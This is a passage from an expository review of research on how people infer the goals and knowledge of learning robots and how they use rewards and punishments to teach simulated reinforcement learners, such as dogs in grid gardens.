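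The latest-move rule also does well in the first two rows because most of the paths headed plainly for one goal. It fails on paths like the one around the gap, where the evidence is in earlier moves.

The third experiment is closest to a trainer's problem because people had to decide whether an agent's detour was deliberate or a mistake. They were more inclined to think it deliberate when the detour was long, and when the agent passed through the same spot from several starting points.

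These are averages over small groups, so they don't show that any one person reasons this way. Participants had also been told beforehand that they were watching intelligent aliens, each moving towards a goal. Unlike someone watching a new robot, they didn't have to decide whether the thing on the screen was rational. The second experiment suggests that people can adjust how much they infer from each move. Its instructions added that scientists weren't sure how the aliens decided where to go, and the best-fitting β dropped from 2 to 0.5, meaning that people treated each move as weaker evidence. The added instruction may have caused this, but judging a goal in retrospect may also just be harder.

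### Wanting one thing and believing another

The maze model leaves out beliefs because it assumes the agent knows where everything is. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) added beliefs, using the example of a hungry student on a campus with two parking spots for food trucks. Three trucks visit the campus, one Korean, one Lebanese and one Mexican, so at least one is always missing. The student can see the Korean truck from his office door, but a building hides the other spot. He walks past the Korean truck, looks round the corner, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one.

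The student evidently prefers Korean food to Lebanese. But if the Korean truck had been his favourite, he would have stopped there in the first place, so he probably wanted the Mexican truck and thought it might be behind the building. The model reaches this conclusion by testing many combinations of desires and starting beliefs. For each one, it updates the student's beliefs as new parts of the campus come into view and computes how likely his route would be.

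Sixteen people rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had expected to find behind the building. The model's correlation with their average ratings was 0.90 for desires and 0.76 for beliefs. The correlations were 0.67 and 0.11 for a version in which the student knew where every truck was from the start, and 0.61 and 0.39 for one in which he never learned anything from what he saw. These figures exclude the 24 scenes (out of 78) that paused before the student had eaten, because many participants found them confusing.

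Beliefs were harder to infer than desires. Baker and colleagues give the example of a hand moving towards a glass, which plainly shows that someone wants a drink. No movement shows as plainly what she thinks is in the glass. Similarly, a trainer will usually judge what a robot is heading for more reliably than what it knows.

Most of the worst mismatches between the model and the participants came from five scenes in which the student took an unnecessarily long route to look behind the building. No combination of beliefs and desires makes that route sensible. A learning agent constantly takes routes like this early in training, so the model is weakest on the kind of behaviour a trainer sees first.

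Later work kept the same approach. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) extended it to what the agent has perceived. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) uses a version of the same formula to infer goals and beliefs together.

### What exploration does to the inference

To see how a learner can mislead an observer who reasons like this, put a robot in the middle of a long corridor with a charging dock at one end (A) and an exit at the other (B). The observer thinks both goals equally likely, and expects each step to go towards the true goal with probability 0.9. In the model's terms, that is a β of about 1.1, since a step the wrong way costs two extra moves. The robot takes three steps towards A and one towards B:

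P(A) = (0.9³ × 0.1) / (0.9³ × 0.1 + 0.1³ × 0.9) ≈ 0.99

Now suppose that half of the robot's steps are random exploration. A random step goes the right way half the time, so the chance that any given step goes towards the true goal is only 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7. The same four steps then give

P(A) = (0.7³ × 0.3) / (0.7³ × 0.3 + 0.3³ × 0.7) ≈ 0.84

An observer who overlooks the agent's exploration thinks there is about a 1 in 80 chance of being wrong about the goal, when the real chance is nearly 1 in 6.

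Exploring half the time is a lot. The simulated cleaning robot explored 10% of the time, which would lower the answer only to 0.97, a negligible drop. The bigger problem comes at the start of training, when the robot's estimates are still uninformative, so even the steps it doesn't take at random are arbitrary.

Suppose the robot decides each of the four steps by coin toss. Of the 16 possible sequences, six have two steps each way and leave the observer undecided. In the other ten, at least three steps go the same way, and the observer ends up at least about 99% sure of a goal the robot doesn't have. Watching longer makes this worse. After 100 coin tosses, one direction is typically ahead by about eight steps. At 9 to 1 for each step of the lead, the odds are about 43 million to one.

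Repetition can also mislead because the formula multiplies the probabilities of the separate steps, which assumes that the robot chooses afresh each time. Before its first feedback, Nexi's program picked an action at random and repeated it, so four steps forward would give odds of 6,561 to 1 in favour of whatever lay ahead. People in the maze experiments were right to take a repeated detour as a sign of purpose, because those agents were supposed to be planners. With a learner, a repeated detour may only mean that nothing has changed its estimates yet.

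A more careful observer would also consider that the robot may not have a goal yet. If heading for A, heading for B and wandering at random all seem equally likely beforehand, then after the original four steps the probabilities are 53% for A, 46% for wandering and less than 1% for B. The steps are strong evidence against B, but they barely distinguish heading for A from wandering. *Mental inference*, by Burger and Jara-Ettinger, treats a similar problem, how people judge what kind of mind an agent has, as a choice between whole models of agents, again by Bayes' rule.

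An observer can therefore see a purpose in random steps or dismiss a learner that is making progress. The calculations don't show how often real people make either mistake.

### Two robots and 34 observers

For *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert and colleagues asked people directly what they thought a learning agent was doing. They did not let participants teach the agent, because a teacher's expectations shape the feedback, and the feedback shapes the behaviour the teacher then sees, which makes it hard to tell what the teacher has understood.

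The study began with nine interviews. Five participants were students who had come across reinforcement learning before, and four knew nothing about it. All nine talked aloud while watching a Q-learning program find its way across a frozen lake with holes in it. Of their 264 remarks, 127 fell into four themes: the program's goals (23), its knowledge (36), how it made decisions (50) and how it learned (18). The rest were about other topics, such as its eyesight, its feelings and how well it was doing.

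The set-up invited human comparisons, because the character on the lake was an elf and interviewers asked what was going on in the agent's "brain". For the main study, the team replaced the elf with a cone-shaped cleaning robot, the ice with a floor and the holes with vases. They also added a robot arm that pushes a box of medication across a table towards a patient. The arm used DDPG, a learning method for continuous movements. Unlike Q-learning on a grid, DDPG can't keep a separate estimate for every situation.

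The 34 participants, recruited online, watched an early, a middle and a late clip of each robot. After each clip they answered a question on each of the four themes, for a total of 816 answers. Hilpert and colleagues split these into 1,105 statements and sorted them.

| Theme | What observers mentioned, with the number of statements | Said there was none |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | completing the task or part of it (276), doing it well (55), learning about the surroundings (13) | 4 |
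| Knowledge | of the surroundings (89), of what the task requires (86), of how to do it (78) | 43 |
| Decision making | by expected outcome (90), from experience (65), undirected or by trial and error (49) | 28 |
| Learning | from feedback (81), by exploring (59), by reasoning or memory (27) | 12 |

The last column shows that observers said 43 times that a robot lacked knowledge but only four times that it had no goal. This fits the order Dennett described, in which people give up on a system's rationality last. But the researchers had told participants each robot's objectives and rewards before showing the clips. The difference may therefore have arisen because participants didn't have to work out the goals themselves.

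Despite the briefing, some observers named goals that the reward didn't contain. The arm's reward depended on the distances between arm, box and target, with a large bonus for delivery. One observer thought it wanted to "safely place it across the table for the patient", and another that it wanted to help elderly people with things they couldn't do alone. These observers may have been describing what the robot was for, which they knew from the cover story, rather than what they thought it was pursuing. But a trainer who did believe the arm wanted to place the box safely would expect it to push gently even when a hard shove would deliver the box just as well, and the reward didn't favour gentle pushing.

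Attributing other unrewarded goals to an agent is less of a mistake. Several observers said the cleaning robot was trying to be efficient. Its reward didn't include speed, but discounting leads a well-trained robot to take short routes as if speed were rewarded. An observer who thinks the robot wants to be efficient will therefore predict its routes correctly.

The cleaning robot used a kind of Q-learning that explores by making random moves, but some observers thought it was following a plan. One thought it had "split the room into four quadrants" to learn where the obstacles were, though no part of the program divides up a room. Another described it as systematically learning the shape of the room. Others who watched the same clips concluded that the robot was deciding at random and learning nothing.

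By the last clips of the training, observers had almost stopped saying that a robot lacked knowledge or was trying to find out about its surroundings. Participants also rated the relevance of each theme from 1 to 7. All four themes averaged above the midpoint in every phase, and the ratings tended to rise. So people found goals, knowledge and decisions more useful for explaining the robots as the robots became more competent, as one would expect if the intentional stance works best on well-designed behaviour.

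The counts can't show how often people would bring up goals unprompted, because participants were asked "What goals do you think the robot has in this video?" and would naturally name one. Their answers to an earlier, neutral question about what was happening in the clip would be a better guide, but the 816 answers come only from the themed questions. One researcher did most of the sorting, and the study didn't measure whether a second person would have sorted the statements the same way. Most of the participants (26 of 34) were men.

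### Progress that observers saw and progress they missed

Participants also estimated, as a percentage, how far each robot had learned its task. Their estimates rose from clip to clip and closely followed the rewards that the robots were collecting. They put the cleaning robot ahead early on and the arm ahead later, as the reward curves did. The order of the clips can't explain that switch, though it could explain the overall rise, because participants knew that the robots were learning and saw the clips in order.

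The videos made progress easier to see than it would be in a real session. The cleaning robot trained for 10,000 runs, but the team filmed only the versions of its policy saved every 500 runs, so all of its training took 94 seconds to watch. A trainer in the room would sit through the hundreds of runs in between, many of which would look the same.

Hilpert and colleagues re-examined the answers in 2026 for *Grounding Insight* and concluded that observers tend to equate learning with visible success. One participant attributed a success to an accidental movement. Another thought the robot had gained knowledge over its first attempts and lost that knowledge when it made another error on the third.

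That error is unsurprising given how the program stores what it learns. In the version of the task that the team rebuilt for the paper, the program's only input is which of the 64 squares the robot is on and which of the two patches of dirt it has cleaned, so it can't detect the vases. Instead, it stores a separate estimate for hitting a vase from each neighbouring square, under each combination of clean and dirty patches. For a vase with floor on all four sides, that makes 16 estimates. A robot that has learned to avoid the vase from the left still has to learn to avoid it from above, and has to learn both again once the first patch is clean. The student in the food-truck experiment needed only one look round the corner. Observers who expect a robot to learn as he did will think it has forgotten about the vase when it hits it from a direction, or at a stage of the cleaning, that it hasn't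 learned about yet.

The rebuilt simulation also shows when the robot was learning. The team tracked the size of the temporal-difference error, which is the gap between the old estimate for a move and the value that the update shifts it towards. The errors were large for roughly the first 2,400 steps, before the robot was visibly collecting more reward. Smaller waves of error continued after its rewards had levelled off, so the robot was still learning when an observer would have thought it had finished.

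This supports the claim that people miss early learning, but a large error means only that the outcome differed greatly from the program's prediction, which isn't always a sign of progress. Hitting a vase produced the largest errors on average, even late in training, because the robot hit vases too rarely for its estimates to settle. An observer who waits for better behaviour before concluding that the robot has learned something will notice learning late, but will be judging it by what the trainer wants.

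### How the same people would have helped

After each clip, the 34 observers also said how they would help the robot learn the task better. Hilpert and colleagues analysed these 204 answers in *Teaching is a Process* (August 2026). They describe a teaching decision by its trigger, objective, signal and strategy, and call this framework TOSS.

The trigger is whatever in the robot's behaviour prompts the teacher to step in. One participant, for example, complained that the cleaning robot wandered aimlessly until it stumbled into dirt. Teachers varied in whether they saw a behaviour as a pattern or a one-off, whether they compared it with the robot's own progress or with the demands of the task, and whether they wanted more or less of it. So one teacher may correct a clumsy push because it falls short of the finished task, while another praises it because it improves on the previous clip.

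The objective is what the teacher wants to change, which might be how the robot moves, whether it succeeds at some part of the task, or what it knows. The signal is how the teacher would communicate this. Participants' answers included approval and disapproval, corrections, demonstrations, plain information and deliberately doing nothing. The strategy is the teacher's general approach. Some participants acted like coaches and responded to the robot as it went along. Others wanted to redesign the robot, like engineers, or to make the task easier, for instance by removing some of the vases. Others would have left the robot alone.

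The objectives about knowledge reveal the most about people's mental models. One participant would "let the robot know where the dirt's and vase are", and another would give it a map. The researchers point out that both participants assumed the robot has an inner model of the world that can take in a stated fact. The Q-learning program stores only its estimates, so an engineer would have to translate the map into hundreds of numbers before the program could use it.

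Another participant, thinking like an engineer, said that the robot "needs to be programmed to learn from its mistakes". The robot was already doing that, so the remark is a clear example of a false belief about how an agent learns. Someone else wanted the robot to avoid squares it had already visited, which is good advice for a person searching a room. It would harm the program's learning, because a reward at the exit reaches the estimates for earlier squares only if the robot visits those squares again.

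Nobody could act on these ideas, so the answers show what people would like to do when no particular interface limits them. Hilpert and colleagues see this as an advantage, because people who teach a real robot soon adapt their methods to it. Again one researcher did most of the coding, although senior colleagues spent 30 hours reviewing it and 26 people checked the framework at a workshop.

The same people watched the same clips, said what they thought the robot wanted and knew, and then said how they would teach it. Comparing these two sets of answers would allow a more direct test than either paper makes, but *Can You See How I Learn?* leaves that to future work. If the people who saw random wandering were also the ones who wanted to redesign the robot, while those who saw a search plan left it alone, that would be evidence that what people believe about the robot guides how they choose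 to help it.

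## Do people use rewards to reinforce an action or to send a message?

Once a trainer has decided what a learner is trying to do, their response depends on what they expect the learner to do with a reward. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of Alex, a two-year-old who gets a hug and some candy after using the toilet for the first time. The candy works as reinforcement if Alex concludes that using the toilet is a good way to get candy, and as communication if he concludes that using the toilet must be correct because his parents gave him candy for it.

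Alex will go back to the toilet whichever conclusion he drew, so his behaviour doesn't reveal which one it was. The candy doesn't reveal which one his parents expected, either. When a lesson consists of a single action, the two hypotheses predict the same rewards. Their predictions can differ only when a task takes several steps and the learner can go back and repeat some of them. Ho, Littman and colleagues designed a task of this kind and reported two experiments with it in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015). The 2019 paper reanalyses those two and adds five more.

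### Two ways to learn from the same number

A reward-maximising learner treats feedback as a quantity to collect as much of as possible. It values taking action aₜ in state sₜ at

Q(sₜ, aₜ) = fₜ + max E[γfₜ₊₁ + γ²fₜ₊₂ + …]

Here fₜ is the trainer's feedback for this action, a number from −1 to 1, and γ is the discount rate. The "max" means that the learner calculates this value as if its later actions will collect the most feedback possible. This is the action value from the example of the cleaning robot's four squares, except that a person now gives the rewards.

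An action-signalling learner treats feedback as evidence of which action the trainer considers correct. It tries to infer π*, the policy that the trainer wants it to learn, from everything that has happened so far:

P(π* | history) ∝ P(π*) × P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, π*) × P(f₂ | s₂, a₂, π*) × …

In each state, it then takes the action most likely to be correct. This uses Bayes' rule, as in the maze experiments of Baker and colleagues, but the roles are reversed and the agent works out what the onlooker wants.

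The learner also needs an assumption about how trainers give feedback. Ho and colleagues programmed theirs to assign feedback f a likelihood of 1/(1 + exp(−2f)) if the action was correct and 1/(1 + exp(2f)) if it was wrong. For a reward of +1, these likelihoods are 0.88 and 0.12, so a +1 multiplies the odds that the action is correct by about 7.4. A −1 divides them by the same factor. Feedback of zero leaves the odds unchanged, so this learner keeps what it has learned when the trainer gives no feedback.

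### The dog that never goes in

A positive reward cycle is a loop of actions that brings the learner back to where it started with a net gain in reward. The computer scientists Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described this problem in 1999.

Suppose a dog is standing on a garden path, one tile from the house, and its owner wants it to go inside. The owner gives +1 for entering, which ends the task, +1 for each step towards the house and −p for each step back. The dog's discount rate is 0.9. Going straight in is worth 1. Stepping back, stepping forward again and then going in is worth

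−p + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 1 = 1.71 − p

The detour is therefore better than going in whenever p is less than 0.71. Each detour returns the dog to the same tile with the same choice, so the detour is better every time. With p = 0.5, pacing back and forth forever is worth (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 2.1, about twice as much as going in.

The owner can stop the pacing by punishing steps back more heavily or praising steps forward less. If steps back go unpunished, the reward for a step forward would have to fall to 0.21 or below. A dog with a discount rate below about 0.62 would go straight in even without punishment, because the later rewards would be worth too little to wait for. So would a dog with a discount rate of 0.9 if the effort of each step cancelled out more than 0.42 of reward.

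Some loops give a small net reward and still do no harm. With p = 0.8, the dog gains 0.1 from each round of pacing, but going in is worth more. Ho and colleagues therefore use a stricter definition in their theorem, in which the loop gives more reward than doing the task correctly. If the trainer's feedback contains such a loop and never changes, a learner that maximises its reward will not settle on the behaviour the trainer wanted.

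Given the same feedback, an action-signalling dog would go inside the house. It would treat praise for a step on an earlier tile as evidence only about what to do on that tile. On the tile next to the house, the +1 for entering and the punishment for stepping back both indicate that it should go in.

Researchers can test for this difference by looking for positive reward cycles. People who mean rewards as messages can create these cycles without noticing, because the cycles wouldn't harm the learner they imagine. Those who expect the dog to collect rewards should avoid creating such cycles, or at least remove them once the dog starts pacing.

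### Judging one step at a time

The experiments use a three-by-three grid of tiles. The dog starts at the bottom left and has to reach the house at the top right without entering the four garden tiles at the bottom right, so it must go up twice and then right twice.

In the first experiment, 39 people recruited online each saw 24 different dogs make one move each, covering every possible move on the grid. After each move, they set a slider that ran from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding, doing nothing and praise to a few treats (+1). At the end, they judged whether a dog would prefer certain sequences of punishments and rewards to getting nothing. For example, 35 of the 39 thought a dog would accept two scoldings to get four praises.

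Ho and colleagues used these judgements to decide whether someone had "knowingly" produced a positive reward cycle. A loop through the garden counted if the person had judged that the dog would prefer their sequence of feedback to nothing. Pacing on the path counted if the feedback for both steps was positive. By this standard, 36 of the 39 people produced at least one cycle, but this doesn't establish that they did so knowingly, since nobody asked them whether they had noticed the cycle.

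A second analysis used the slider values as rewards and calculated what a reward-maximising dog would do. With a discount rate of 0.99, the feedback of 38 people would have made it walk in circles. The 2015 paper also reports that 36 out of 39 people gave feedback that was positive overall for one particular six-step loop, which follows the path almost to the house and returns to the start through the garden. The loop earned the dog 1.20 on average.

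Shocks and treats seem like natural reinforcers, while scolding and praise seem more like messages, so the slider might have mixed two kinds of feedback. The team checked this with 80 more people. Half used a purely physical scale (shock, tap, rub, biscuit) and half used a purely verbal one (two strengths each of scolding and praise). Cycles appeared in the feedback of 36 of the 40 people with the physical scale and 35 of the 40 with the verbal one.

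The team also sorted the original 39 people by their overall pattern of feedback. Fifteen rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones, as the communication hypothesis predicts. But 16 did something that neither hypothesis had predicted. They rewarded the dog for stepping onto any path tile, even when it was walking away from the house, and punished it for stepping into the garden. The remaining eight fell into smaller groups. (The 2015 analysis, which measured similarity differently, produced groups of 17, 17 and 5. Only one person in it gave feedback suited to a reward-maximising dog.)

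Most of the 16 had understood the task, since all but five mentioned the house when they described what the dog should learn. Ho and colleagues suggest that these participants may have wanted to teach "stay on the path" first, or that they expected the dog to recognise path and garden as two types of ground. Their feedback is even worse for a reward-maximising dog, which could now earn praise with every step by pacing back and forth. But it doesn't suit the action-signalling learner either, because equal praise for stepping towards the house and away from it gives that learner no reason to prefer either direction. The first experiment is good evidence against reinforcement, but fewer than half of the participants gave the kind of feedback that the action-signalling model describes.

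### Training one dog for a week or two

A trainer who sees 24 dogs once each can't adjust to any of them. In the second set of experiments, people trained one dog over several game days and believed their bonus depended on how well it later did the task alone. In fact, the researchers had programmed all its moves in advance. The dog moved at random at first, improved, and then did the task perfectly for a while. On a later day it walked the six-step loop so the researchers could see what feedback people gave.

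In the first version, with 37 people and two perfect days, the dog still received an average reward of 0.67 for the loop, and 24 people gave the loop net positive feedback. In the second, with 41 people and seven perfect days, the average was 0.19, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero.

People did cut their rewards as the dog improved. By the day of the loop in the longer version, the reward for a correct step along the path had fallen from near the top of the scale to about 0.43. Ho and colleagues stress that the rewards never reached zero, and that someone trying to remove a cycle could have done so much faster. But the trend makes the result less clear-cut than the first experiment's. Some of these trainers may have been weaning the dog off rewards, as the 2015 paper suggests. The dog also never exploited their praise before the loop, so they had no evidence that they needed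 to change.

These trainers were also good at judging how well the dog was doing. Their ratings of its ability correlated with its true chance of choosing a correct move at 0.95 on average, and their ratings of its day-to-day improvement had a correlation of 0.44. The observers who missed learning in the cleaning robot had a harder job, because that robot's estimates could change while its behaviour stayed the same. The dog had no hidden estimates, so its steps fully showed its ability.

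### Dogs that took advantage

The third set of experiments consisted of three studies, each with 180 people, and used dogs that really learned from the feedback. Each participant trained one of six programs for ten game days. A day ended when the dog reached the house or had taken ten steps.

Two of the six learners were action-signalling learners. One started with every possible policy equally likely, and the other was limited to policies that would make sense if each tile were good, bad or neutral in itself. The remaining four maximised reward. Two of these used Q-learning, like the cleaning robot, and two were model-based, meaning they used a map of the garden to plan the most rewarding route. Both types had a neutral version, which assigned untried moves a value of zero, and an optimistic version, which assigned them a high value and so tried more of them.

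In one study the dogs moved at random 20% of the time, and in another they never did. In the third, the learner was a four-year-old boy called Alex who had been playing in the mud. People had to use only scolding and praise to teach him to reach the bathroom along a wooden floor without stepping on the white carpet.

In all three studies, people taught every kind of learner to keep mostly to the path, and they also got the action-signalling learners to finish the task. The reward-maximising learners mostly stayed on the path, where they could keep earning praise. In the first two studies, people had less success with the learners that were better at maximising reward. They did worse with the planners than with the Q-learners, and worse with the optimistic versions than with the neutral ones. When a reward-maximising learner did go to the house, it was usually because it hadn't learned how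 much it could earn by staying outside.

People who watched a dog pace up and down didn't stop praising it any more than people whose dogs were going into the house. In the study with random moves, the average reward for correct steps differed by only about 0.002 between the two kinds of learner, on a scale from −1 to 1. The planners, which exploited praise best, received slightly more of it than the Q-learners. In the study without random moves, where the pacing was most obvious, people gave the reward-maximising dogs slightly more reward for steps close to the house. In the study with the boy, there was no detectable difference.

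Praise for correct steps did fall slightly over the ten days, by 0.01 to 0.03 a day from a start of about 0.6 to 0.7. In the study with the fastest fall, praise would take about 15 days from the start of training to reach 0.21, the level that would have stopped the dog in the worked example. In the other two studies, it would take more than six weeks.

### Could the trainers have done better?

The learners in these studies were simulations, and Ho and colleagues chose how the simulations worked. A real dog has its own reasons to go into a house or to lie down after the tenth lap. The theorem allows for such motives, but the simulated learners had none. So the experiments can't establish whether parents and dog owners run into positive reward cycles at home, and the paper lists this as an open question. A programmed robot is closer to the simulations because its only rewards are often the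 ones people give it.

Training was also short. Trainers could respond at most 100 times, over ten days of up to ten steps each, and in that time they had to notice that the dog was stuck, guess why, and try something else. Someone who trained the same dog for a month might well work out the problem.

But a trainer with the right approach had enough time. For each learner, Ho and colleagues simulated 1,000 trainers who followed a fixed incentive strategy. They gave a large reward for entering the house from the path, moderate punishments for stepping back or into the garden, and nothing for other correct steps. This strategy eventually taught the task to all six learners, including the two that treated feedback as a message. A second group of simulated trainers differed mainly in that they also praised the correct steps, and they succeeded mostly with the action-signalling learners.

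The team had chosen the learners' settings partly by checking that simulated trainers could teach them in the time available, so people didn't fail because the learners were impossible to teach. The success of the incentive strategy also rules out the explanation that people were playing safe because they didn't know how the dog learned. The safe choice was to withhold praise until the dog reached the house. Participants instead praised actions that looked right, and don't seem to have considered the different ways the dog might learn.

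This leaves open an explanation that has little to do with messages. A trainer who thinks that the dog cares only about the treat in front of it would also praise each correct step. A reward-maximising learner with a discount rate of zero repeats whatever earned the best feedback in each place, and the 2015 paper notes that it then agrees with the action-signalling learner about the best action. The people in the first experiment did say that a dog would put up with two scoldings to get four praises, so they thought that dogs take later rewards into account. But someone can believe that and still never imagine a dog walking away from the door to be praised for coming back.

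Ho and colleagues also accept that people may mix the two uses of feedback, reinforcing actions and sending messages. If rewards were purely signals, a trainer could just as easily use shocks to mean "correct" and biscuits to mean "wrong", but hardly anyone would. The signal seems to get its meaning from being pleasant or unpleasant. Rewards may have other uses too, since people training robots in real time also give them to encourage what they hope the robot will do next.

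### Which learner suits people best?

*Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (Chuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tested the short-sighted learner directly. The researchers reasoned that whichever kind of learner people find easier to teach must be closer to what people assume a learner is like.

The garden had four tiles in a row with a door at the right-hand end, and the dog started on the tile next to the door. The aim was to teach it to head for the door from every tile. Since the dog only learns about a tile by standing on it, the trainer first has to drive it to the leftmost tile and then teach it to come back. The researchers computed that an ideal teacher who knew exactly how the dog learned would need 11 steps on average. They also proved that this number is the same for every learner in the family they tested, if the teacher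 can give rewards of any size.

The analysis covered 749 people, each of whom trained three dogs of one type for up to 40 steps per dog. A "brain scanner" on the screen showed the dog's current preferences on every tile. For about half the participants, the display also changed as they dragged the feedback slider, so they could preview the effect of a reward before giving it.

| Learner | Dogs trained, with preview | Dogs trained, without preview |
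|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, γ = 0 | 51% | 47% |
| Q-learning, γ = 0.1 | 47% | 47% |
| Q-learning, γ = 0.45 | 37% | 35% |
| Q-learning, γ = 0.9 | 22% | 25% |
| Action-signalling, adding up feedback | 30% | 33% |
| Action-signalling, averaging feedback | 27% | 26% |

Among the Q-learners, success fell steadily as the dogs became more far-sighted, which fits the earlier experiments. The preview had no detectable effect on success, although people who had it needed slightly fewer steps when they succeeded. This suggests that people didn't struggle with far-sighted dogs just because they lacked information about the dogs' current preferences.

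Surprisingly, the action-signalling learners did hardly better here than the most far-sighted Q-learner, although people taught them easily in the 2019 studies. Chuang and colleagues conclude that people assume their student is predictable and responds to immediate control. That may be right, but a simpler explanation is how these learners store feedback.

Suppose a dog has received +1 three times for going left from a certain tile, and the trainer now wants it to go right. The Q-learners in this study had a learning rate of 0.9, so each new estimate is 90% new feedback and 10% old estimate. A single −1 takes the estimate for "left" from almost 1 to about −0.8, and the dog changes direction. A learner that adds up its feedback starts from a total of 3 and needs four punishments before the total drops below zero, and a learner that averages its feedback also needs four.

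In this task, the trainer has to teach the learner one action on every tile and then the opposite, which favours learners that forget quickly. An ideal teacher would avoid this problem by giving tiny rewards on the way out and full-sized ones on the way back, but few people would think of that. The study didn't include a Q-learner with a lower learning rate, so its results can't distinguish a preference for short-sighted learners from a preference for forgetful ones. In the nine-tile garden, a good memory was an advantage because the right move on each tile never changed.

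The comparison also makes the two hypotheses harder to distinguish. Chuang and colleagues show that an action-signalling learner that averages its feedback is mathematically a Q-learner with a discount rate of zero and a learning rate that shrinks with experience. The same program can therefore be described as interpreting signals or as maximizing immediate reward. For an engineer, the safer lesson from both studies is that people judge each step on its own, so a learner that adds expected future praise to the value of a step is likely to misinterpret their feedback. Knox and colleagues had already made Nexi's program ignore future reward by setting its discount rate to zero.

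No new replication of the dog experiments seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. The 2020 study isn't fully independent of the original experiments, because Ho and Joseph Austerweil worked on both.

### Punishment as a message

If people use feedback to communicate, they should care whether the learner understands the message, not only whether the learner suffers. *Exploring Teaching with Evaluative Feedback* (Sarin and Cushman, 2023) reviews several experiments on how people punish wrongdoers that offer some evidence that they do. In studies from 2009 to 2014, people who punished someone for wronging them were satisfied only if the offender signalled that they understood why they had been punished. In other studies, people chose a milder punishment because it conveyed the right message, or didn't punish at all when the offender was likely to misunderstand.

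In the four experiments of *Punishment*, by Sarin, Ho and colleagues, people expected a punishment that caused the offender no loss, but carried a clear message, to work as well as one that imposed a loss, and in some situations they preferred the first kind. They readily looked for the message in a punishment, and expected offenders to learn more from it when the punisher's intention was easy to work out. *Undoing harm*, by Mott and Solomon, tests whether punishments aimed at harming the offender communicate something different from punishments aimed at the offence.

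People who receive rewards also look for messages in them. In research on school-like tasks that began in the 1980s, Wulf-Uwe Meyer and others found that learners took praise as a good sign when the teacher didn't know how able they were. When the teacher did know, they took praise as a bad sign and criticism as a good one, presumably because they inferred that a teacher who praised them for something easy had a low opinion of their ability. Learners who simply enjoyed praise and disliked criticism would not react this way.

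All of these studies are about people dealing with people, and several measure what participants expect a punishment to achieve rather than what anyone learns from it. They make it more plausible that the dog trainers were communicating, but they don't show that people treat a robot the same way.

Sarin and Cushman also ran their own experiment on how people choose feedback. They showed 243 people a set of 64 objects that varied in six features, such as shape, colour and pattern. One object was worth 100 points and the others 1 point each. Participants knew which object was valuable and had to guide a learner to it with ratings from "very bad" (−2) to "very good" (+2).

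The researchers scripted the learner's choices. On its second try, the learner got only the shape right, and on its third, the shape and the colour. The fourth try had three versions, and in each the learner's object had exactly two correct features and was worth 1 point. In the first version, the learner kept the shape, which it had now got right three times in a row, and added a new correct feature. It received an average rating of −0.27. In the second, it kept the colour, dropped the shape and added a new correct feature, and its average rating was −0.93. In the third, it dropped both and got two new features right, and its average rating was −1.32.

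Trainers who passed on the number of points, or counted the correct features, would have rated all three choices the same. Sarin and Cushman think people were tracking what the learner had understood and wanted to establish common ground before moving on to anything new, which would be a slow but careful way to communicate. However, the best-rated learner always kept the shape and the next one always kept the colour, so people may have felt that an object of the right shape looked closer to the target. They may also have been annoyed when a learner abandoned something they had just approved of, which would require them to remember the last few rounds but not to reason about the learner's beliefs.

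### Would a message be the better way to teach?

In *Social is special*, Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) argue that people are right to teach by using feedback as a message, provided the learner can interpret it.

Their argument rests on the difference between reward and value. Honey is rewarding in itself, while opening the jar is valuable because it leads to the honey. A trainer who knows how to get the honey can save the learner a lot of trial and error by pointing out which actions are valuable. But if the learner treats the trainer's approval as one more reward, opening the jar becomes rewarding in itself, and the learner may open and close it repeatedly to get more approval. The trainer then has to find and punish every such loop, which takes more foresight as the task gets longer.

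A learner who reads approval as information about value can also infer things the trainer never commented on. Ho and colleagues describe a toddler whose mother scolds him for climbing onto a chair. From the chair he could reach the kitchen counter, where there is a shiny object she knows is a butcher's knife. If he asks himself why she objected, he can infer that climbing onto the counter and playing with the object are bad ideas too. A learner that only registers an unpleasant experience with the chair has no reason to connect it with the knife rather than the refrigerator, which is also always there.

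The paper further argues that a message continues to affect behavior when the person who sent it is absent. A father who praises his daughter for sharing her toys hopes that she will go on sharing when he isn't there. If she shares only to earn his praise, she should stop when he stops praising her. In a 2011 study by Lucy Cooke and others, children received stickers or praise for eating a vegetable they disliked. One month and three months after the rewards had ended, they were still eating more of it than children who had been offered it without a reward. That is hard to explain if the children ate it only for the rewards, though it doesn't prove that they had understood the rewards as a message, since stickers worked as well as praise.

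If teaching with rewards and punishments depends on working out what the teacher has in mind, animals that can't do so should rarely use it. Ho and colleagues find little solid evidence that animals train each other this way, and much of it is anecdotes from the field, though they concede that such teaching may be hard to detect. In the closest case, female cowbirds flick a wing in response to certain songs, and males then sing those songs more often. Dogs are an exception because they respond to human signals such as eye contact in a way that wolves do not. An owner who uses biscuits to send messages may therefore be less mistaken about a real dog than about a simulated one.

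The argument is about what would work best between a teacher and a learner who understand each other, and Ho and colleagues admit that most of their evidence for the necessary abilities comes from studies of imitation, not of reward and punishment. It also implies that the same habits will do harm when the learner is a program that maximises reward. Pacing is one such harm, and another comes from trainers giving less feedback once they are satisfied. In 2001, Charles Isbell and others found that people often stopped giving feedback to a learning program after it had got something right, much as the trainers in the longer dog experiment gradually cut their praise.

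People usually take silence after a success to mean that nothing needs to change. An action-signalling learner treats silence the same way, because feedback of zero leaves its odds unchanged. But a Q-learner with a discount rate of zero and a learning rate of 0.1 treats each silence as a reward of zero and lowers its estimate for the action by a tenth. After seven silent repetitions, the estimate the trainer built up has fallen by more than half.

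## How does feedback change with what the trainer thinks of the learner?

Trainers often praise a correct action less once they think the learner has mastered it, so their feedback depends on what they believe about the learner as well as on the action. Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal of MIT were among the first to study this, using a computer game about a robot learning to bake a cake.

### Teaching Sophie to bake

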